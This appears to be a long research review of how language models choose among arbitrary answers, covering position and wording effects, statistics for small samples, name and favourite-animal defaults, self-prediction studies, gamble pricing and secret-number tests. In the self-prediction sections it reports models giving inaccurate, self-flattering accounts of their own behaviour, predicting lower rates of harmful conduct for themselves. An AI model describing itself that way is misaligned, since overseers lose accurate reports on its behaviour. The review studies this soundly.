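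Researchers can test whether a choice responds to a reason by changing the reason. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 word pairs, such as "sun" and "moon", and told it to give each word with a probability of 50%. It chose one designated word from each pair 75.5% of the time when that word came first and 62.6% when it came second. When Yang and Zhang kept that word first but lowered its requested probability to 49%, the model never chose it. The change of one percentage point overrode the model's preferences for that word and for the first position. The model still failed to produce the requested mixture, as GPT-4o had in Jang and colleagues' test, but its preferences affected its choices only when the instruction favored neither word.

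Alonso's extra sentences are harder to interpret because they contained no instruction. A sentence about black coffee raised "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%, which fits its meaning. A sentence about a bakery case cut "sweet" from 90.3% to 38.3%, the opposite of what Alonso expected. A word in the prompt can make an associated answer more or less likely without giving a reason to prefer either option.

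### How many answers are enough

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a proportion $\hat p$ measured in $n$ answers, the textbook formula is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. When $\hat p$ is near 50%, the margin is about 31 percentage points for ten answers and 15 for 40. Alonso's report gives the 15-point margin for ten repetitions, but it applies to 40 answers, the number each model gave for a pair across all four conditions. Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, the web version of the audit, gives the margin for those four conditions.

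The textbook formula breaks down for small samples and lopsided results. If all ten answers are the same, it gives a margin of zero, as if ten trials had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated data and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

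with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. The two methods compare as follows:

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 20 of 40 | 35% to 65% | 35% to 65% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Detecting a small lean toward one answer takes many more answers than these. A researcher needs about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 60 to 40.

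A large audit also produces some impressive results by luck. One of Alonso's 42 models returned no usable answers, which leaves 41 models and 30 pairs, or 1,230 combinations with up to 20 answers each before any extra sentence is added. A fair coin gives a split of 15 to 5 or worse in about 4% of sets of 20 tosses. If every model's answers had been fair coin tosses, about 51 combinations would have passed the usual 5% test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00004. At that threshold, 18 out of 20 fails and 19 out of 20 only just passes. A researcher who picked one model and one pair before looking at any data would not need this correction. Alonso treats results for single combinations as exploratory because each rests on very few answers, not because of the number of tests, and considers totals such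 as the 802 answers for "sweet" and "bitter" robust.

Answers attributed to the same model may also have come from different installations of it. Alonso sent the prompts through OpenRouter, which spreads requests over several hosting companies unless the caller specifies one, according to its *provider routing* page. Nine companies served DeepSeek v3.2 during the audit and 13 served Llama 3.3 70B. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists several differences between such hosts, including the numerical precision they run a model at and the safety filters they add. In Alonso's data, the rate of choosing the first word differed by up to about 8 percentage points between hosts of the same open-weight model, so a gap of that size between two models could come from the hosting. Closed models mostly avoid this problem because each had effectively one host.

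### A hundred answers of "Marcus"

A request for a name has thousands of valid answers. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith made 37,500 requests for a random male or female name, split equally among five Claude models. Smith varied the prompt in 360 ways, with about 100 trials of each. On the plainest request for a male name, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 trials. By the Wilson interval, its true rate on that prompt was at least 96%, so another name could still appear a few times in a hundred.

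Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 214 different names in its 7,500 trials, but most of them were rare. Its answers had an entropy of 4.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of names, which is how many equally likely names would be just as hard to predict:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=2^{H}=2^{4.47}\approx 22$$

The effective number of names can be far below the number that appear. If a model gives one name half the time and splits the other half equally among 64 others, 65 names appear, but the entropy is 4 bits and the effective number is 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each had an entropy of around 6.3 bits, or about 79 effective names.

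Half of Smith's trials used a longer prompt, with instructions to consider names from every culture and period and to imagine them as a uniform distribution. Across the five models, the longer prompt more than doubled the number of different names and added about one bit of entropy. Names like "James" and "Emma" gave way to names like "Ekundayo" and "Sigriður". In Sonnet 4.5, however, entropy fell from 3.9 bits to 3.1, or from about 15 effective names to 9. "Amara" made up 48% of all its answers to the longer prompt, including all 105 in one condition that specified a female name.

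Sonnet 4.5's overall entropy is higher than its entropy on either prompt because the two prompts produced almost entirely different names. Pooling two equally large sets of answers adds at most one bit to their average entropy, and it adds the full bit only when the sets have no names in common. The average of 3.9 and 3.1 is 3.5, so the pooled entropy could be at most 4.5 bits, and Smith measured 4.47. The figure of 22 names therefore describes a mixture of the two prompts, and a user who sends only one of them will see fewer.

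Smith also tried putting random characters or words in front of the request. The models gave 288 different names without this text and nearly 800 with the most effective kind, four or eight ordinary English words. But random text didn't always vary the answer. In one condition, every request began with a different string of 32 random characters, and Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" all 111 times.

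The reply format may also affect the answer. Smith required every name in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, found that asking for JSON can by itself change a model's default. When asked to name a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in 20 ordinary chats but always did in JSON. Parikh retested 144 cases in which a model had regularly given an unusual answer. JSON changed the answers significantly in 76 of them, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 10%. "Marcus" is therefore Opus 4.5's default for that prompt in that format, and the model might give other names in ordinary conversation or in a story.

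Two other studies looked at names in stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Under an ordinary prompt, a model's most common name accounted for over a fifth of its named characters on average. When they banned each model's 20 most common names, the top name's share fell to 8%, but other names became common. Ministral 3 14B moved from "Elias" to "Veyra", and Gemma 3 27B began to use "Hemlock". Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but afterwards it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. An unusual name is weak evidence of originality when the prompt has ruled out the usual ones, and the same applies to GPT-4o's switch from 42 to 37.

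Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, made 20,000 requests for a story, worded in five ways, and found a lighthouse in about half of the results. These are the rates of that word and the three most common names, per million words:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
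| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models shared the setting, but three each favoured a different name, and Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom used any of those names.

### Whether different models share defaults

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the replies to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and scored each pair for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Replies from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while replies to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

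Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to the same request will resemble each other more than replies to different requests do. They measured the similarity between replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Typical pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison, though much less than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its unrelated replies are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

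Jiang and colleagues described the replies to a request for a metaphor about time as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of those replies by what they compared time to, and found rivers in 90% and weaving in only 3%. So the models did share a default, but weaving was just one of many small groups. The river is also an old and common metaphor for time among people, and neither study measured how often people would choose it.

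One-word answers can be compared without measuring similarity. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, sent 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. When the prompt was to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh compared 20 of the categories with surveys that recorded the first example people gave, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. In the surveys, 31% of people named an oak first. The surveys asked American students around 2004 to list several examples, so the tasks weren't identical. Parikh also gave each model a single vote, to match the one answer per person. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer still took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's.

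Even answers that depart from the shared default tend to depart in the same direction. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

The shared default also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. "Diamond" was 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone, but 88% when a smaller group of 44 models was asked for a precious stone. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that the default also varies by language. "Serendipity" was the most common word only in English. The most common answer was the word for "sun" in Russian and Spanish, and the word for "cat" in Japanese and Polish.

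Models can agree because of a feature of the prompt. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six models logic puzzles with several correct solutions. In one kind of puzzle, pairs of models shared a default solution 63% to 91% of the time, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The default was often the solution that a simple search would reach first if it tried the values in the order listed. When Hou and Tang reversed that order in tests on three of the models, the share of answers matching the newly predicted solution rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Someone who used only one order could have mistaken this effect of the prompt for a preference shared by all six models. The models could usually find another solution when given extra facts that ruled out the default.

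### Telling random choices from fixed ones

The temperature setting does not show whether a model could easily have given a different answer. Opus 4.5 repeated "Marcus" with random sampling switched on, and Yang and Zhang found that even a temperature of 2 hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-certain answers. When one option's score is far enough ahead, sampling almost always selects it. Temperature zero can make a model with two almost equally likely answers give the same one every time. Requesting it may also have no effect. Only 58 of the 105 models in Parikh's census became noticeably less varied when Parikh requested temperature zero, and none of those 58 were Claude models.

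Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, propose a test that uses each of a model's answers to generate the next prompt. They tell the model how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and ask it to predict the number of heads in 100. If it answers 70, a computer simulates ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The new count goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. Cui and Yu run these chains from different starting counts and check whether they converge.

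A model that always repeats the proportion it has just seen predicts 70 heads in 100 tosses after seeing 7 in 10. The next ten simulated tosses may give 6 heads or 8, and the count can keep changing until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The average count across chains that start at 7 stays at 7, because ten tosses of a coin give, on average, the same proportion of heads as the coin's probability of heads. If a chain that started at 7 ends at 10 with probability $q$ and at 0 otherwise, its average final count is $10q$, which must equal 7. So 70% of chains that start at 7 end with all heads, compared with 20% of those that start at 2.

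By contrast, if a model drew at random from a fixed set of expectations, updated by the tosses it had seen, its chains would gradually settle into the same distribution wherever they began. In Cui and Yu's experiments, all at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini's final results depended on the starting count almost exactly as the formula predicts, but those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not. The pattern can change with the task, since every model's chains, including GPT-4o-mini's, converged when the question was how long a man of a given age would live.

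If the starting point still matters after many rounds, the model is not sampling in the way the method assumes. Convergence is weaker evidence that it is, because the simulated tosses are themselves random. For example, a model that always adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before working out the proportion would predict 67 every time it saw 7 heads in 10, yet its chains would never get stuck at either end and would eventually stop depending on where they started. GPT-4o's chains all ended at heads wherever they began, and Cui and Yu suggest that it may be nearly deterministic except that it avoids predicting zero heads. For a single question such as a request for a name, repeating the same prompt in fresh conversations measures the spread of answers more directly.

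### A short protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether a model leans towards an answer can apply these controls in five steps:

1. Start a fresh session for each answer, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Use the same model version, hosting company, temperature and reply format throughout, and keep every failed reply in the records.
2. If the prompt lists options, show them in each order equally often. Count the answers by word and by position before adding the two orders together.
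3. Repeat the test with several paraphrases and report each one separately. A hundred answers to one wording give a precise result for that wording only, so ten wordings with 20 answers each are better evidence of a general lean than 200 answers to one.
4. Measure the default on the plain prompt before testing any change to it, and give its confidence interval.
5. Write down the predicted answer, the number of trials and the result that would count against the prediction before collecting the test data. Hou and Tang recorded their predictions for new puzzles in this way. On the puzzles where their search rule and a simpler rule that took the items in name order gave different predictions, the search rule matched more of the answers in all six models, by 26 to 45 percentage points.

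## Asking for a favourite animal

When asked for their favourite animal, language models name the octopus most often, although it rarely appears on lists of people's favourites. For *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models from five companies the question 113 times each. Of the 2,486 responses, 37% were octopus, 24% dolphin and 12% dog. The tiger was fourth at 4.8%, almost entirely because Grok 3 nearly always named it.

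These totals don't show how consistent each model is. "Octopus" would have a 36% share if eight of the 22 models always gave that answer and the rest never did, but also if all 22 gave it in 36% of their runs. Harrington notes that individual models had stronger favourites than the totals suggest.

In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) found even more agreement among four leading models. He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal in ten new chats each. The first three chose the octopus every time. Gemini chose it seven times and the dolphin three times, twice only after the follow-up "If you had to choose?"

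### Asking for the second favourite first

Schwitzgebel then opened three more chats with each model and asked for its second favourite animal before its favourite. These are the answers in both sets of chats:

| Question | Favourite asked first (40 chats) | Second favourite asked first (12 chats) |
|---|---|---|
| Second favourite | Not asked | Octopus 11, crow 1 |
| Favourite | Octopus 37, dolphin 3 | Crow, raven or corvids in general 8, octopus 2, owl 1, humpback whale 1 |

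"Octopus" is thus the default answer to both questions. Once a model has named it as the second favourite, it can't also name it as the favourite without contradicting itself, so the next question has much the same effect as the instruction "Do not pick 42" had on GPT-4o. Only Gemini contradicted itself, naming the octopus as both its favourite and its second favourite in one chat.

It is less obvious why the replacement was usually a corvid, a member of the crow family. The dolphin was the only alternative to the octopus in the first 40 chats, and corvids were not among the common answers in Harrington's survey. The models had justified the octopus by its intelligence, for which crows are also famous. An answer praising a clever animal may have made another clever animal more likely, but Schwitzgebel did not test this.

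### Predicting the other answer

In ten of the 12 chats, the model had named the octopus as its second favourite and something else as its favourite. In each of the ten, Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if first asked for its favourite. The model answered "no" or "probably not" every time, and in eight of the chats it repeated the favourite it had just given. Grok called the crow its "genuine, consistent #1", but it had chosen the octopus in all ten chats that began by asking for its favourite.

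One reader objected that models have no preferences, so nobody should expect them to predict their own answers. Schwitzgebel replied that the experiment doesn't depend on whether they have favourites. The question is about what text a model would produce, and anyone can check the prediction by starting a new chat. A model with no favourites could still have answered correctly that it would probably have said "octopus", or that its answers depend on the order of the questions. In one chat, ChatGPT came close to such an answer when it replied that it had no fixed preferences.

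Asking for a favourite animal can test a model's self-knowledge because the question has no correct answer. A factual question would not work, since a model that predicts it would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may simply know the capital.

Schwitzgebel also asked what percentage of the time each model would name the octopus as its favourite. ChatGPT and Grok put it at or near zero. Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini gave two estimates, 0% and 30%. These estimates are weaker evidence, because a model could take the question to be about conversations like the current one. On that reading, an estimate near zero would be about right, because the octopus was then the favourite in only one of the 11 chats in which a model had named it second. The earlier question can't be read this way because it specified a different order.

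### Objections to the test

The samples are very small, but this matters less for the main result than for the details. Even if Claude's true rate were 25%, its highest estimate, it would answer "octopus" in all ten chats only about once in a million attempts. Three chats per model are far too few to compare the models after the reversal or to say how often any of them prefers crows, since the Wilson interval for three identical answers out of three runs from 44% to 100%.

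Schwitzgebel used the ordinary chat applications, which may add hidden instructions or information about the user. Schwitzgebel suggests that such additions, the choice of models, the exact prompt and model updates could help explain why the octopus was so much more common than in Harrington's survey. Hidden text that was the same in every chat would not explain why reversing the order of the questions changed the favourite. Schwitzgebel deleted the chats, so nobody can check the exchanges. A smaller repeat with ice cream gave a similar result for ChatGPT and Grok, which tended to choose mint chocolate chip for whichever place Schwitzgebel asked about first. Claude and Gemini were less consistent.

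A more serious problem is that the model could see its earlier answers when it made the prediction. It had just written that crows are its favourite, so its denial might reflect a pull towards consistency rather than a lack of information about what it would have said in a new chat.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a similar failure when the model had no earlier answer to defend. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 decisions such as whether to approve a loan, once with the person's race and gender and once without, and measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Stating race and gender moved Qwen's answer by 1.34 on average, a factor of about 3.8 in the odds. When they told Qwen to estimate what it would have decided without knowing these facts, its answer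 was 5.46 away from the one it really gave without them, a factor of about 235. The same instruction increased GPT-4.1's distance from 3.85 to 9.24.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the prompt left out race and gender, the copy's answer showed the model what it would have decided without that information, so it no longer had to imagine this. Both models mostly adopted the copy's decision when they received it. A model with such a tool could settle Schwitzgebel's question by asking a copy for its favourite animal.

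### Whether the conversation creates the speaker

Another reply to Schwitzgebel concerns what "you" refers to. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that a user may be best understood as talking to the conversation thread, not to the model that produces many such threads. Perhaps a chat that begins with the second favourite creates a speaker who really does like crows best. That speaker would be right to name the crow, and a different speaker would have named the octopus in the other chat.

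Schwitzgebel replies that the model described the other conversation wrongly whether or not the speaker existed before the first question. If the speaker did not exist by then, an accurate reply would have been that a different first question would have produced someone else, who likes octopuses best. None of the models replied this way. If the speaker did exist, it would have named the octopus if first asked for its favourite, so its denial was false.

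The dilemma shows only that changing the speaker's identity does not make the prediction correct. The crow may still be the speaker's real favourite within the chat.

### Larger tests of self-prediction

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Laine and colleagues gave models situations where two rules applied equally well and asked them to predict which one they would follow. In an invented example, the sequence 1, 2 could continue with 3 by adding one or with 4 by doubling. All the models predicted their own choice only slightly better than chance.

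Training can improve such predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. They then ran the prompt separately to check. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to that type of question. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

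Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models used information an outsider lacked. They trained GPT-4o on the same record of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour they had used to train Llama, and Llama still predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that only that model can use. Lindsey cites a competing explanation from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it would have an advantage even without an ability to examine its own workings.

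The same dispute continues over newer results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that untrained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). In one task, they asked a model to predict, without writing out any reasoning, how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. However, the instruction to predict may only have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues interpret a change they observed inside a smaller model in this way.

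Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added a control that the other experiments lacked. They asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, how they would behave in nine existing tests. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". One test measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user pushes back, separately for each subject. They compared predicted and measured rates with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation:

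| Source of the prediction | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | Exact test questions | 0.35 |

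Asking models about themselves gave no better predictions than asking about AI in general. The answers were more flattering, though, and predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower. The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although a small improvement is within the margin of error.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why these results differ from Binder and colleagues'. When a model is asked how it would answer one prompt, it can partly carry out the computation that produces the answer. No single computation represents a rate across many situations, so the model cannot read the rate from one. Schwitzgebel's percentage question is about such a rate. The question about the reversed order concerns a single prompt, but the model has to answer it with a different conversation already in its context.

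In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions much like this second one. They changed a detail of a prompt, sampled new replies and recorded whether the behaviour changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels in the code. Models trained to predict such effects on themselves improved substantially, including on types of prompt absent from the training data. But when Qwen3-8B was trained on Llama 3.1 8B's records, it predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and the same held with the models swapped. The researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

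Karvonen and colleagues also exclude from their main results cases where a minor rewording changes an answer for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna. They did not expect that anyone could predict these changes. Many answers to underdetermined prompts change in this way, so success on their test might not carry over to favourite animals.

### When a lean counts as a preference

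A preference, in the ordinary sense, should stay the same when details unrelated to the options change. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests this with choices between short-term and long-term options in 30 models. The experimenters reversed the order of the options and changed their labels from a and b to x and y. Most models kept their choices under new labels when the time horizon made the choice clear, but were less stable at intermediate horizons. Some shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the same choice appeared in a different scenario.

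*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' leanings depend on wording. Five models chose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities. Each pair appeared in both orders and under 50 similar questions, giving 20,000 comparisons per model for each type of item. Some leanings appeared in all five models, which chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time and favoured names popular among babies born in 2020 over less popular ones.

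The wording of the question still affected the answers. With about 400 comparisons for each wording, chance would typically move a rate of 70% by only two or three percentage points. In all 21 of the leans that Blumer and colleagues examined, the differences between wordings were larger than chance could explain. Some had an obvious cause. When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically or the number that came first in numerical order, which reversed its usual lean towards larger numbers. Blumer and colleagues could not explain why a request to "identify your preferred option" also produced unusual results.

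Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found more stability when they studied preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products in nine open-weight models. Each model's most likely answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, and these answers varied more between models than between wordings of the prompt. This is compatible with the results for names and numbers, since wording can affect the answers and still matter less than the choice of model. These models had little consensus even on their most likely answers, so the agreement on octopuses is not typical of every subject.

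Leans may be more stable when the options differ greatly. Another experiment asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose between 12 options, which ranged from designing a water filter to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants, and included doing nothing. It used five question templates and two response formats, free text and JSON. The experimenter converted the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the softmax formula at a temperature of 1 to the ratings of two options. Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Both models, in both formats, agreed on which tasks were better than doing nothing, which had a rating of zero. The size of the ratings changed with the format, in some cases by more than the margin of error, partly because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, whereas JSON forced a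 choice.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of \$10 and another a 20% chance of \$40. Both are worth \$8 on average. Some people choose the first but would demand a higher price to sell the second, so their choice and their prices rank the gambles in opposite orders. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971.

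A 2026 experiment tested for it in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs like this one and eight in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the model was asked in separate calls to choose a gamble, to price the safer one and to price the riskier one. Three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions brought the total to 25,920 calls.

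Let $c$ be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and $v$ the share of comparisons in which it has the higher price, with ties split evenly. A randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn price comparison then disagree with probability

$$I=c(1-v)+(1-c)v$$

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

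A high rate does not by itself show a conflict between choosing and pricing. A model that tossed a fair coin for both would have an inconsistency rate of 50%. But it would choose the safer gamble and price the riskier one higher just as often as it did the opposite. The difference between the two kinds of disagreement is

$$c(1-v)-(1-c)v=c-v$$

which is zero whenever choices and prices favour the safer gamble equally often. Random variation in individual answers cancels out over many runs, whereas a real difference between $c$ and $v$ remains. The results for the main prompt format were far from balanced:

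| Reasoning setting | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

At the lowest setting, the models chose the safer gamble 29.4 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. The total of 48.4% is close to that of the coin-tossing model, but the imbalance rules out random choice as the explanation. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models but did not remove it. The models rarely made inconsistent judgments when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general.

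A common explanation for the human pattern is that people give more weight to probability when they choose, and more weight to the dollar payoff when they name a price in dollars. Models might do the same, or they might have learned the pattern from the many published examples of preference reversal. The experimenter proposes repeating the test with less familiar kinds of gamble to tell these explanations apart.

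## Choosing a secret number

If a user asks a chat assistant to think of a number and keep it secret, the assistant usually replies that it has one in mind. If the user then asks for the number, the assistant names one. The model could have chosen this number one turn earlier, as the answer implies, or produced it for the first time when the user asked. The conversation would read the same in both cases.

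Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a difference without asking for the number. They told a model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 and not to say it. This was followed by an acknowledgement, worded the same in every trial, that the model had thought of one. They then asked a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the number was 7. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers, at a temperature of 1, and tested 17 models.

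### The sum-to-one test

Suppose the model chose a number $x$ before the question arrived, and picks each possible number with probability $P(x)$. If it answers honestly, it says yes to "Is it $i$?" only when $x$ equals $i$. The probability of a yes is therefore

$$P(\text{yes to } i)=\sum_{x=1}^{n}P(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x=i]=P(i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[x=i]$ is 1 if the two numbers are the same and 0 otherwise. Adding up over all the questions gives

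$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{yes to } i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(i)=1$$

The probabilities of a yes add up to 1 however strongly the model favors some numbers. A model that picks 7 in 70% of conversations and 3 in the rest would say yes to 7 with probability 0.7, to 3 with probability 0.3 and to any other number with probability 0. The derivation assumes that the number doesn't depend on the question, which is true if the model chose it beforehand.

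These are the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

| Number in the question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.605 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.085 |

With 200 conversations per number, the total has a margin of error of about 0.11, so 1.085 is compatible with a true total of 1.

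Most of the other models had totals far below 1. Eleven of the 17 were below 0.05, including the May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which never said yes. (The figure given for o1-mini, −0.005, must be a mistake, because a sum of frequencies can't be negative.) The remaining totals were 0.205 for o3-mini, 0.465 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.640 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.980 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B.

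A model that denies all ten numbers either holds none of them or is not answering honestly, and the test doesn't show which. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models hold no number and treat each question as a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right, so "no" is the likelier answer. If so, each "no" is sensible by itself, and the problem appears only across all ten answers.

### Passing without a number

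An honest model that holds a number must have a total of 1, but a total of 1 doesn't show that a model is honest and holds a number. A model that holds no number and says yes to every question with probability 0.1 also has a total of 1, as does a model that always says yes to 7 and no to every other number.

A researcher could test for the first of these models, which says yes at random, by making ten copies of one conversation and asking about a different number in each. A model that had already chosen a number would say yes in exactly one copy. The random model would do so with probability $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. It would deny all ten numbers about 35% of the time and accept two or more about 26% of the time.

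Huang and colleagues' conversations with GPT-4o were identical up to the question, so the answers in ten such copies, one asking about each number, would be independent draws. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would accept exactly one number in about 49% of such sets, none in 24% and at least two in 27%. A model with a number in mind would accept exactly one number in every set, so GPT-4o's answers don't match that pattern, even though its rates add up to close to 1.

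The total also moved far from 1 when Huang and colleagues changed the range:

| Numbers in the range | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's total | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

With three numbers to choose from, the model accepted each of them 73% of the time on average. The good result for ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence.

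Lowering the temperature to 0.1 brought GPT-4o close to the model that always says yes to 7. It accepted 7 in 89.5% of conversations and 6 in 8.5%, for a total of 0.985. The prompt and the weights together might fix the same number in every run, or the model might lean towards "yes" whenever a question mentions 7, and the total can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A secret object and a magic trick

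Huang and colleagues also tried a longer game, in which a model that had not settled on an object should eventually contradict itself. The model had to choose an object privately and then answer up to 250 randomly generated comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. The questions drew on a list of 60 objects that the researchers had ranked by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The game ended when no object could fit all the answers, for instance if the model had answered that its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

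GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its 200 games. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after about 41 questions on average and completed none.

A player who has an object in mind compares it with the one in the question and can forget every earlier answer. A model with no object has to find a reply that agrees with everything it has already said, which gets harder as the game goes on. The contradictions fit this second description, but a control experiment makes them much weaker evidence than they seem. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct rankings, or reminded it of the object at every question, or both:

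| Help given to GPT-4o | Average questions before a contradiction | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| Rankings | 55.3 | 3.0% |
| The object | 68.3 | 21.0% |
| Rankings and the object | 87.8 | 27.5% |

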